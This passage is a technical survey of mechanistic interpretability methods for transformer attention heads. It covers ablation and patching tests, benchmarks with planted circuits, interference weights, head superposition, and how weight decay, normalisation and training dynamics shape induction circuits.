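Ablation replaces a head's output to test whether the model depends on that head. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which the head may never produce on its own, so later layers can receive inputs unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input.

Suppose the second layer of the four-token circuit contains two complete copies of the induction head, a and b. Zero ablation after A B C A gives these results:

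| Heads removed | Output score of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | over 0.99999999 |
| a | 10 | 0.9999 |
| b | 10 | 0.9999 |
| a and b | 0 | 0.25 |

Removing either head alone lowers the probability of the correct token by about 0.0001, but removing both lowers it by 0.75, which leaves the model at chance among four tokens. If you removed only one head at a time, you would wrongly conclude that each head is unimportant and that no head in this layer performs induction.

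Part of the problem is measuring the probability, which is already saturated at a score of 10. The score falls by 10 with each removal, so measuring it instead would reveal both heads. But this fails if b is a backup head in a later layer that reads the output block and writes only when that block is empty. Removing a then activates b, and the score stays at 10. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, list such backup behaviour among the complications of real language models.

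Finding this kind of redundancy requires removing heads in groups, and there are too many groups to test them all. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about which heads belong together, or they can sample groups at random. Some methods include robustness to group removal in their definition of a component. In the parameter decomposition from the company Goodfire, for example, unneeded components must be removable in any combination.

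Even a successful group ablation shows only that the model depends on something these heads provide. Removing the previous-token head destroys the induction behaviour, but so would removing a head that supplied a constant value later layers rely on.

### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching is a more specific test. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a chosen detail, then copies one component's activation from one run into the other. If the output changes, that component carries information about that detail.

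Path patching replaces a message along only one route, so other components still receive the original. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, describe the general form of this test. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the possible routes between them through the residual stream. A proposed circuit is a small set of edges. The test keeps the clean prompt's messages on those edges and replaces the messages on all other edges with those from a corrupted prompt. If the model still behaves as it did on the clean prompt, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

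Replacing the message from the first head to the induction head can distinguish the two designs for induction, K-composition and Q-composition. In the K-composition design, replacing the message to the induction head's keys breaks the prediction, while replacing the message to its queries has no effect. In the Q-composition design, only replacing the message to the queries breaks the prediction.

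When heads share a step, testing a single path can understate the step's importance, just as testing a single head can. Suppose two first-layer heads each write half of the previous-token label. In the sequence A B C A, changing one head's message at position 2 so that its half encodes "previous token is D" lowers the attention score of B from 10 to 5. That is still far above the other scores, so the probability of B drops only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. Changing both messages lowers the probability to 0.07.

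Tan and colleagues derive this kind of interaction in general. If two edges carry small changes $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ to the same input of a component, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta m_1^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_2,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured outcome with respect to that input. When this term isn't zero, a list with one importance score per edge can't fully describe the circuit. Distributed implementations are where such terms should matter most, and many automated methods for finding circuits produce exactly such a list.

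### Interchange interventions

Patching shows that information passes through a component, but not whether that information is the variable specified in the design. An interchange intervention tests this by making the same replacement in the network and in the design, then checking whether the two outputs agree.

The four-token design has a variable for the previous token at each position. Take A B C A as the base input and B A D A as the source. On its own, the base gives B and the source gives D. Now run the base, but replace the previous-token head's output with its output from the source:

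| Position | Base token | Label from the source | Attention score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B (false) | −10 |
| 2 | B | B | 0 |
| 3 | C | A | 10 |
| 4 | A | D | 0 |

The label "previous token is A" is now attached to the C, so the design predicts C, which neither input produces by itself. If a trained model also switches to C, its head almost certainly carries something that works like the design's variable. Ablation can't provide this evidence, because the model failing without the head would be consistent with many explanations of what the head does.

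If two first-layer heads each write half of the label, swapping only one of them leaves half a match on B and half on C, so the two answers tie. Swapping both gives C. This is direct evidence that the step is distributed, because the pair passes the test and neither head passes it alone.

Researchers summarise many such swaps as interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interventions after which the network and the design produce the same output. Researchers can also use a distributed interchange intervention, which rotates the activations and swaps some of the rotated coordinates rather than a whole head. A method called DAS learns a suitable rotation, which lets researchers find variables that don't line up with the original axes.

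*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) sets out causal abstraction, the theory behind this kind of test. A map translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and interventions must have the same effect on both. Whether the two match always depends on the map. If the map can draw on a whole layer, clean and distributed circuits may both score 100%. To find out whether a step is located in one head, one has to map the algorithm's variable for that step to that head alone and see whether the test still succeeds.

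*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the parts matched to the design can pass every swap, and so score perfectly, while unmatched parts also influence the output. It therefore adds a second test, which swaps the unmatched parts and requires the output to stay the same.

Even if a hand-designed circuit passes the interchange test, it may not be the only explanation that fits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat agreement with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that the model implements it. They cite the finding in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. The interchange test can therefore rule out a particular hand-designed circuit more firmly than it can confirm one.

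### Checking the tests on planted circuits

Testing a method for finding circuits requires models whose circuits are already known. Models compiled with Tracr meet this need, but their weights are mostly zeros, unlike those of ordinary trained transformers. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover programs from compiled weights and identified this difference as an obstacle to practical use.

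Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to narrow the gap. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 with circuits from compiled programs and one with a simplified circuit for the indirect-object task. They start with a compiled model and train a new transformer, usually with more heads, to have the same circuit. They assign each head of the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one. The training objective has three parts:

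- The new model must give correct outputs.
- After a swap in an assigned head or MLP, it must give the same output as the compiled model after the corresponding swap.
- After a swap in any other head or MLP, its output must stay correct for the base input.

Training of the 16 main models continued until they passed both kinds of swap every time on validation data. The third part was essential because without it, heads and MLPs outside the planted circuit had substantial effects on the output, even though the assigned components passed their own tests. At least in these small models, gradient descent placed some of the computation outside the heads the researchers had chosen unless training prevented it.

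The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models. Gupta and colleagues used the collection to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which tests edges by intervention, clearly outperformed a gradient-based method called subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), although earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand showed little difference. The training may have favored ACDC, because the retrained models had very small gradients, which could handicap methods that rely on them.

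The results also depended on the kind of ablation. With mean ablation, only components in the planted circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, components outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct as ground truth, or that zero ablation may be as unreliable as many researchers believe.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out another possible gap in the original training, which swaps one unassigned part at a time. Two unassigned heads could carry the same information, and a later layer could discard the output of whichever one was swapped. They instead swap a random subset of the unassigned parts, including each with probability one half. They call the concern speculative, but it is the same redundancy problem as in the ablation example, here within the benchmark.

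Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 models to the collection and kept the 8 that passed their check. They then trained a graph network on some of the planted circuits and used it to find the edges of others, with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.946 (1 is perfect). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) supplies 84 circuits with 163 annotated components to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for one task, recognising whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and trained 100 variants of each. The similarity they measured between internal representations averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort the numbers, but only 0.01 between these and the two that count. Variants of the same program scored significantly higher still. This is encouraging evidence that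 researchers can recognise a shared algorithm in models with very different weights.

Success on these benchmarks doesn't show that a method would recognise a distributed attention circuit. In the InterpBench models built from programs, the training objective forces each head of the design to have one counterpart. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained models in which several circuits share an MLP layer, but kept the circuits from overlapping in attention heads. The indirect-object model in InterpBench is a partial exception, since each step of its circuit corresponds to a whole layer of four heads, but the labels don't specify how those heads divide the work.

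The benchmarks also don't show what ordinary training would produce. The models are small, and each InterpBench model performs a single algorithmic task. Gupta and colleagues say that a method that fails on these models won't give faithful results on the largest language models, so the benchmark is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for real transformers.

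### When a difference is only noise

If a trained head contains all the connections in the hand-built design and thousands of others, the extra connections might belong to another algorithm or be by-products of fitting many directions into a space with few dimensions.

Take a circuit that should copy three tokens, each to itself, but has only two dimensions available. The best it can do is to place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another. The design's table of connections and the one that results are

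$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second table, each token appears to suppress the other two only because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, not because the model learned that relationship. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic call these table entries interference weights.

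Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks that pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained two networks that differed only in their random seed and compared corresponding connections. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests comparing attention circuits across training runs, since a departure from the hand-built design that recurs is more likely to be part of the algorithm. Olah and colleagues present the note as preliminary, and in some of their other toy models separate runs arrive at the same interference.

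Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. Here, an interference weight is a connection between interpretable parts of the model that is either irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is useless, but it does little damage because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it.

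They measured each connection in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it, and its helpfulness is how much the model's error would rise. The connection to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. Across the whole model, deleting the least effective 70% of connections raised the error by only about 0.01 nats, from around 3.3. Size was a much poorer guide to which connections could be deleted, though some of the largest connections were real. For example, the largest connections in a feature that responds to Chinese text promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

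One feature in the same model marks newlines in blocks of code, although its strongest positive inputs came from position information, which would suggest that it tracks location in the text. Position reached the feature by two routes, one direct and one through attention, and the two almost exactly cancelled, so their sum contributes little more than a constant. Comparing weights along either route alone would have shown a large departure from any sensible design.

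An extra connection should count as a different algorithm only after checking that it affects predictions on real text. Even with this check, not every trained model will look as sparse as a hand-designed circuit. In a random sample of connections, Turner and colleagues found that 47.6% were helpful on average, which still leaves tens of millions of helpful connections in a one-layer model. They suspect that the remaining density comes largely from describing the model in terms of the wrong units.

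Interference is also part of what the network computes. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that it is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. They aren't fully convinced that AI alignment research can ignore it. A connection that is harmless noise on ordinary text may matter on text that combines tokens that didn't appear together in the training data.

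## Why would training keep a behaviour in one head or spread it over several?

Spreading a behaviour over more heads can reduce interference. A head of size 64 compresses a large vocabulary into 64 dimensions, and if the resulting codes are random, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.125 in magnitude. If a second head attends to the same position and copies 64 other directions, the typical overlap drops to about 0.088. A model with a 768-dimensional residual stream would need 12 heads of size 64, all with the same attention pattern, to copy everything at a position.

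Training usually penalises large weights as well as prediction error, so a second head is worthwhile if it reduces the error by more than its weights add to the penalty.

### Skip-trigrams that share a source token

A layer may also have more rules to implement than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced a toy model of this case, using small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. These skip-trigrams all started from the same token but required different outputs, like the three earlier rules that start from A. Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent, because the OV circuit reads only the shared token. When the rules outnumbered the heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

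In the earlier solution to the three rules, the third answer emerged only when two heads' outputs were added. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gives a more general method, in which one head cancels the other:

- Head a always attends to the current token. It writes the answer that would be right if A had appeared: C at B, D at C and B at D.
- Head b attends to A if the text contains one, and otherwise to the current token. At A it writes nothing. At any other token it writes the exact negative of what head a writes.

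With the usual unembedding, which multiplies the output by 10, the scores come out as follows.

| Text | Head a adds | Head b attends to | Head b adds | Probability of the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ... B | 10 to C | A | nothing | 0.9999 |
| D ... B | 10 to C | B | −10 to C | 0.25 |
| A ... D | 10 to B | A | nothing | 0.9999 |
| C ... D | 10 to B | D | −10 to B | 0.25 |

Each head is misleading on its own. Head a alone would make the model predict C after every B, whether or not an A came first, while head b just suppresses C after B when no A has appeared.

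A fourth or fifth rule needs another direction in each circuit but no extra heads, so two heads of size 64 can hold 64 such rules without overlap. The algorithm has only two parts, however many skip-trigrams there are. One part predicts, and the other cancels the prediction unless A is present. Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of the example.

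Trained models don't learn this tidy version either. According to Anthropic, the heads divide the skip-trigrams between them. A possible reason is that many arrangements give the same predictions. In the table, for example, the two heads could swap roles for D only, so that head b predicts and head a cancels, without changing any of the model's predictions. With $n$ rules there are $2^n$ such arrangements, and only two of them have one head doing all the predicting and the other all the cancelling. For ten rules, that is 2 out of 1,024. Unless something besides accuracy favours the tidy version, training is unlikely to produce it.

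### Five attention units in two heads

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), avoids the counting problem by fixing the number of computations in advance. There are five attentional features, each with its own sparse attention pattern $A^k$ and sparse OV matrix $W^k$. The target is the sum of their outputs, passed through a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero). The model has only two heads. It receives the five patterns and learns a table of ten numbers to combine them into two, and it uses the same numbers to combine the five OV matrices.

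Let $m_k$ be the pair of numbers that says how much of feature $k$ goes into each head. Before the ReLU, the model's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W^l x_j.$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the outputs the model should produce, and they have the right size if each $m_k$ has length 1. The other terms are errors, in which one feature's attention pattern moves another feature's information. These errors would vanish if all five pairs were orthogonal, but at most two directions in a plane can be mutually orthogonal. If the five were spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours would overlap by 0.31 and the rest by −0.81.

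Anthropic reports that the learned arrangement strongly resembles the geometry of its earlier toy models of superposition, in which features spread out into regular shapes. The effect mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense. That makes sense because an error does less damage if each feature writes to only a few coordinates.

This is a clearer case of superposition than the skip-trigrams, but it is less like a real attention layer because the model receives the correct attention patterns and only has to mix them. A real head has to produce a pattern from its own queries and keys, and softmax prevents negative attention weights.

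### Two heads where one would do

Heads can also share a task that one of them could do alone. In the toy task of *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a sequence contains two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, among irrelevant tokens. At the final token, which is always 0, the model has to identify the pair. Order doesn't matter and the two numbers can be the same, so there are ten possible answers. The correct output for the token a head attends to depends on the other signal token, which that head may not be attending to.

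The trained model had two heads of size 5, and each attended to the first signal token present in a strict order of priority. Head 0's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1's was the reverse: 1, 4, 3, 2. The reversed orders ensure that the heads cover both tokens whenever the two differ. A head's choice can also rule out some pairs. If head 0 attends to 3, there can be no 2 in the sequence, so it need not promote the pair (2,3). The next table shows an idealised version.

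| Signal tokens | Head 0 attends to | Head 0 promotes | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 promotes | Promoted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | 4 | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) | (3,4) |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | 1 | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) | (1,2) |
| 3 twice | 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | 3 | (2,3), (3,3) | (3,3) |

The post presented this as a second kind of attention superposition. A reader objected that a single head could solve the task if it had at least four dimensions. The head would attend equally to both signal tokens, and each token would add 2 to the score of every pair that contains it once, or 3 if the pair contains it twice. If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, the pair (3,4) averages 2, (3,3) and (4,4) average 1.5, and the other pairs that contain a 3 or a 4 average 1. So the model has enough heads for the task, and by Chan's narrower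 definition, two heads are not in superposition if they split a job that one of them could do.

A co-author of the post largely conceded the point, agreeing that distributed representation and interference are not enough for "true" superposition, but defended a harder version of the task that two heads of size 1 still solved perfectly. The single-head solution doesn't work there because one dimension can't keep four tokens apart.

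The easier version, in which the model has two heads of size 4 or more, is better evidence of what training produces. The authors reported that the model still learns the reversed preference orders rather than the simpler solution. Heads can therefore share a computation even when heads and dimensions aren't scarce, perhaps just because both heads are available when training starts. The evidence comes from one small task, the authors call their analysis far from exhaustive, and they didn't vary how often the signal tokens occurred.

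### Undoing the overlap with gates

A gated attention block is an attention layer meant to separate shared rules. It replaces a trained layer, has more heads than the original, and is trained to produce the same outputs. Each new head has a gate between its QK and OV circuits, which multiplies the attention weight for each pair of positions by a number between 0 and 1. The training penalty is lower for one fully open gate than for two half-open ones. The value and output weights have a fixed scale, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the gates and enlarging the outputs.

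In one test, researchers trained the original model, a one-layer transformer with four heads, on five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. For each of four of the five rules, one head gave the right answer whichever other heads the researchers removed. The fifth rule was spread over all four heads. In a gated block with eight heads, a single head was enough for every rule.

The penalty applies only when several heads move information between the same two positions. In the task with pairs of signal tokens, the two heads usually attend to different positions, so gates would not separate them. Gates would not separate heads in different layers either. Even where the method works, it shows only that a layer with twice as many heads could implement one rule per head. The original layer may not have contained five separate rules, since two heads can implement all five by predicting and cancelling.

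### Weight decay and the cost of a second head

One pressure in the other direction comes from weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training. In its simplest form, it adds the sum of all squared weights, times a small constant, to the quantity that training minimises. Predictions depend only on a head's product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, so training is free to choose the pair of factors with the smallest squares. Their cost is

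$$\min_{W_O W_V = W}\; \tfrac12\left(\lVert W_O\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V\rVert_F^2\right) = \sum_k \sigma_k = \lVert W\rVert_*.$$

The $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $W$, and their sum is the nuclear norm. They come from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Each term takes the input's component along one direction, $v_k$, scales it by $\sigma_k$ and outputs the result along another direction, $u_k$. The directions $u_k$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $v_k$.

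The proof takes two steps. The factors $W_O = U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $W_V = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$ achieve this cost, since the squared entries of each add up to $\sum_k \sigma_k$. No other factors can do better, because

$$\lVert W\rVert_* = \operatorname{tr}(U^\top W_O W_V V) \le \lVert W_O\rVert_F\,\lVert W_V\rVert_F \le \tfrac12\left(\lVert W_O\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V\rVert_F^2\right).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The same result applies to the query and key matrices.

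In the version of the four-token induction head with a start token, the QK circuit adds 10 for each of four possible matches, so its nuclear norm is 40. The OV circuit copies four tokens at strength 1, so its nuclear norm is 4. The table leaves out the start token's contribution, which would widen the gaps.

| Arrangement | QK cost | OV cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Two heads match everything, each writes half | 40 + 40 | 2 + 2 | 84 |
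| Two heads match everything, one copies A and B, the other C and D | 40 + 40 | 2 + 2 | 84 |
| One head matches A and B, the other C and D, both copy everything | 20 + 20 | 4 + 4 | 48 |
| Two heads match everything, one writes $3W$, the other $-2W$ | 40 + 40 | 12 + 8 | 100 |

Splitting the OV circuit between two heads leaves its total weight penalty unchanged, but the second head also needs its own copy of the QK circuit, which adds to the penalty. Softer attention reduces the penalty on both copies, but a single head with equally soft attention would have a lower penalty still. Weight decay therefore favours a single induction head, provided that head has enough dimensions. If the behaviour has to move more directions than one head has, the model must either add a second QK circuit or lose some of the information.

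For unrelated skip-trigrams, each with its own source, current token and output, the same calculation gives an equal weight penalty whether one head implements ten of them or ten heads implement one each. This is because each of the ten heads needs only its own skip-trigram's part of the QK and OV circuits. Weight decay thus discourages copies of an induction head, but not a polysemantic head that combines unrelated skip-trigrams.

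Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, wanted a penalty that would also separate unrelated rules. They used it in a wide "replacement layer" that they trained to imitate an attention layer of an existing model. For each head, the penalty multiplies the two nuclear norms instead of adding them:

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

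With $\beta = 3/4$, the penalty for ten skip-trigrams of strength 1 is $(10 \times 10)^{3/4} \approx 32$ in one head but only 10 across ten heads, so the penalty separates them. Splitting the OV circuit of an induction head between two heads multiplies the penalty by $2 \times (1/2)^{3/4} \approx 1.19$, so the penalty keeps it together. In practice, Jermyn and colleagues found replacement heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They think this is most likely because they hadn't optimised the training well.

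This product penalty is a research tool, and ordinary training uses nothing like it. The derivation for ordinary weight decay compares finished solutions, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would merge two half-formed induction heads into one. Many language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the result applies to them only approximately.

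### Orthogonal directions inside a head

A clean implementation also needs separate kinds of information to occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives a reason training might produce this. The singular vectors of a QK circuit are orthogonal by definition, so if each matched one feature the head uses, those features would be orthogonal too.

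Their toy model represents each token as a sum of features, each a direction in space. One part of the training objective rewards the model for recovering the features from the sum. The other part trains a single attention head to attend when certain pairs of features are present, one in the query token and the other in the key token. The model learns the feature directions and the attention weights together.

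Without the attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the head had to respond to one pair of features, those two became orthogonal to all the others. The head's QK circuit had only one large singular value, whose singular vectors pointed along the two features. The same happened with 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, and pairs that were more important for attention had larger singular values.

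Franco and colleagues also prove some special cases. Let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be the only pair of features that matters. The best QK circuit in their setting is then

$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,\bigl(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\bigr)\bigl(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\bigr)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the query features and key features are spread through space. If the spread is even in all directions, these matrices only rescale the vectors, so the circuit lines up with $x_1$ and $y_1$ exactly. A slightly uneven spread tilts it slightly. The proof assumes a target attention pattern generated by a matrix of this same form and shows that training must recover that matrix, so the choice of target does much of the work.

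Another theorem explains the orthogonality. If the head is fixed and one pair of features already lines up with the head's singular vectors, a second pair will become orthogonal to the first, as long as this doesn't make the attention less accurate. This proof also assumes much of its conclusion, because the objective explicitly penalises overlap. A language model's training loss has no such term, so it would discourage overlap only to the extent that interference harms the model's predictions.

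Fewer pairs aligned when features were rare. With four pairs, all aligned when each feature appeared in 7.4% of tokens, but only one did at 2%. This could matter for language, where many features are rare.

Alignment was also incomplete when there were more pairs than the head had dimensions. In a head of size 5 with up to ten pairs, the most important pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the least important all shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head could then respond to the query feature of one pair in this group combined with the key feature of another. A second head could separate these pairs, but the toy model has only one head, so it can't show whether training would use a second to do this.

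In real language models nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. A head's attention score for two tokens splits into one term per singular vector:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j).$$

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms in the split should be large. Softmax responds to differences between scores, so the researchers applied the split to the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

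The first experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model with checkpoints saved throughout training. It tested one indirect-object prompt, in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew, on 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. At the start of training, many terms contributed to the score. By the end, one to four of the 64 were typically enough to reach the total. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this sparsity, even though it left the singular values unchanged. The sparsity therefore depends on the particular directions and is not a by-product of the matrix's low rank. In GPT-2, most of the 11 heads tested also needed only a few terms.

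Franco and colleagues' counts make the heads look simpler than they are, because they include only the fewest terms whose sum reaches the total. Some terms are large and negative, so a few positive ones can reach the total while many others cancel out. A separate measure of sparsity doesn't have this problem, and it also improved during training. But the tests covered only heads already known for specific jobs, on a single task, and some of those heads showed little sparsity.

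A head with near-orthogonal features may still work together with other heads. Franco and colleagues mention earlier evidence that some singular vectors are almost identical in several heads, which would be expected if the heads shared a step or performed it redundantly. They leave open how a model allocates singular vectors across its heads.

### What normalisation requires

The normalisation layers in most current language models give training another reason to keep subspaces orthogonal. In the common arrangement called Pre-Norm, the model divides each residual-stream vector by its length before an attention layer reads it. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that this can mix information a circuit is supposed to keep separate. If a vector is the sum of a position part, a token part and a previous-token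 part, a head that reads only the position receives

$$\frac{x_{pos}}{\lVert x_{pos} + x_{token} + x_{prev}\rVert}.$$

The other two parts no longer appear in the numerator, but they still affect the length in the denominator.

This causes no trouble in the four-token circuit, because every vector after the first layer is a sum of three orthogonal unit vectors and so has length $\sqrt3$. But suppose the vector for "current token B" had length 3 instead of 1. The length at B's position would rise to $\sqrt{11}$, and weights that normally give a match score of 10 would give only 5.2 there. The induction head's keys would still read only the previous-token label, but the match score would depend on which token carried that label.

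Menary and colleagues prove that avoiding such interference altogether requires the subspaces to be orthogonal and the part of the vector in each to have a constant length, so that it lies on a sphere. If the normalisation comes after the query, key and value matrices, an arrangement they call QKV-Norm, linear independence is enough, as it is without normalisation.

The damage depends on how far the matching token outscores the others. Changing the length of the query scales all the scores equally, so it never changes which token scores highest, but changing the lengths of the keys can. If two tokens score 10 and 9.5, a 6% increase in the second key's length reverses their order. Menary and colleagues call such a switch "circuit collapse". It can't happen in the hand-designed circuit when the non-matching tokens score zero, because rescaling their keys leaves those scores at zero.

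In small transformers trained on addition, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to in the Pre-Norm model had lengths within 20% of the median, whereas QKV-Norm produced a much wider spread. This result is consistent with the required geometry, but it doesn't show that the individual subspaces were orthogonal or of constant length. The difference between Pre-Norm and QKV-Norm was also smaller in one variation of the model.

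To estimate how much interference would matter, they added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values. Adding 1% noise in all layers at once lowered accuracy by roughly 10%, mostly by affecting heads with broad attention. Heads that focused on a single token were more robust. It took 11% noise to switch 1% of their attention patterns to another token, or 7.5% and 5.5% in two variations of the model. The noise was artificial, and they did not observe interference between subspaces directly.

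Removing the constraint did not improve the model. Pre-Norm and QKV-Norm were almost equally accurate on problems like those in training, at 91.4% and 91.0%. On the most complex new problems, Pre-Norm reached 66.7% and QKV-Norm only 46.8%.

Pre-Norm's requirement conflicts with the pressure to store more features than there are dimensions, because those features can't all be orthogonal. A trained model may have to compromise by keeping cleaner subspaces for information that determines where sharp heads attend and allowing more overlap elsewhere. The requirement doesn't determine the number of heads, however, because two heads that each write half of a previous-token label can satisfy it just as well as one head that writes all of it.

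## Do small transformers trained on a known task learn the circuit a person would write?

Weight decay, interference and normalisation push training in different directions, so theory alone isn't enough to predict what a transformer will learn. Researchers also train small transformers on tasks with a known solution and compare what they learn with the hand-designed circuit. In the simplest case, the model has one head for each step, so it can't split a step between heads in the same layer, but its weights could still contain many connections that the design lacks.

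### An induction circuit in three numbers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, a standard transformer with two attention layers and one head per layer learned an induction task. Each text lists pairs of an item and a label, then repeats one item, and the model has to give its label. The researchers multiplied the trained matrices by the token and position embeddings, so that each entry links one token or position to another. In each resulting matrix, nearly all the strength lay on one diagonal line within one block. The three lines are the links of the four-token design: each position to the one before it, the current token to a matching label, and the copied token to the prediction. The rest of each matrix contains weak noise, some of it from random starting weights and randomness in training.

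The researchers explain the tidy result by a symmetry of the task, which they analyse in a simplified model. No item or label is special, so one can rotate all their vectors together without changing the distribution of the data. The average gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights, must then stay the same too. If $G$ is the gradient for a block of weights that compares tokens with tokens, this means

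$$G = F\,G\,F^\top \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } F.$$

Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this condition, so a block of $D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the size of a token's vector, has only one number that training can change. The simplified model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64, but training can move them in only 19 directions.

In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form the induction circuit. The circuit formed slightly sooner when only these three numbers were allowed to change, so it doesn't need the other connections in order to form. The researchers also proved that the time it takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

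The proof that training stays in 19 dimensions assumes that all weights start at zero and that every training step averages over all possible data. The simplified model also gives each head's output its own coordinates, so the theory assumes orthogonal subspaces. In real text, words differ in frequency and meaning, and a head may do better by treating them differently. The argument therefore predicts clean weights only where the data have no such differences.

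### Three places for the same circuit

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on an induction task. The hand-designed circuit needs only two layers, and any two of the three heads can form it. The researchers varied the initial strength of the link from layer 1's output to layer 2 and of the link from layer 2's output to layer 3.

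| Previous-token head | Induction head | Initial weights that favour this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both links strong |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Link from layer 1 to layer 2 strong |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Link from layer 2 to layer 3 strong |

The second row is surprising because the strong link favours a circuit that doesn't include it. The first circuit also seems to need a strong link from layer 2 to layer 3, even though it doesn't use that link. Musat and colleagues suggest that this link strengthens the third circuit, which holds back the second. So the initial strength of a circuit's own parts doesn't reliably predict whether it will win.

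The boundary between the third circuit and each of the others is sharp, so a small change in the initial weights near it turns the layer-2 head from a previous-token head into an induction head or an idle one. The first two circuits share the previous-token head in layer 1 and can grow together, so the boundary between them is gradual, and a model near it might have induction heads in both later layers. A researcher who expects a certain head to do a certain job could therefore find nothing there, even though the model has learned the design elsewhere.

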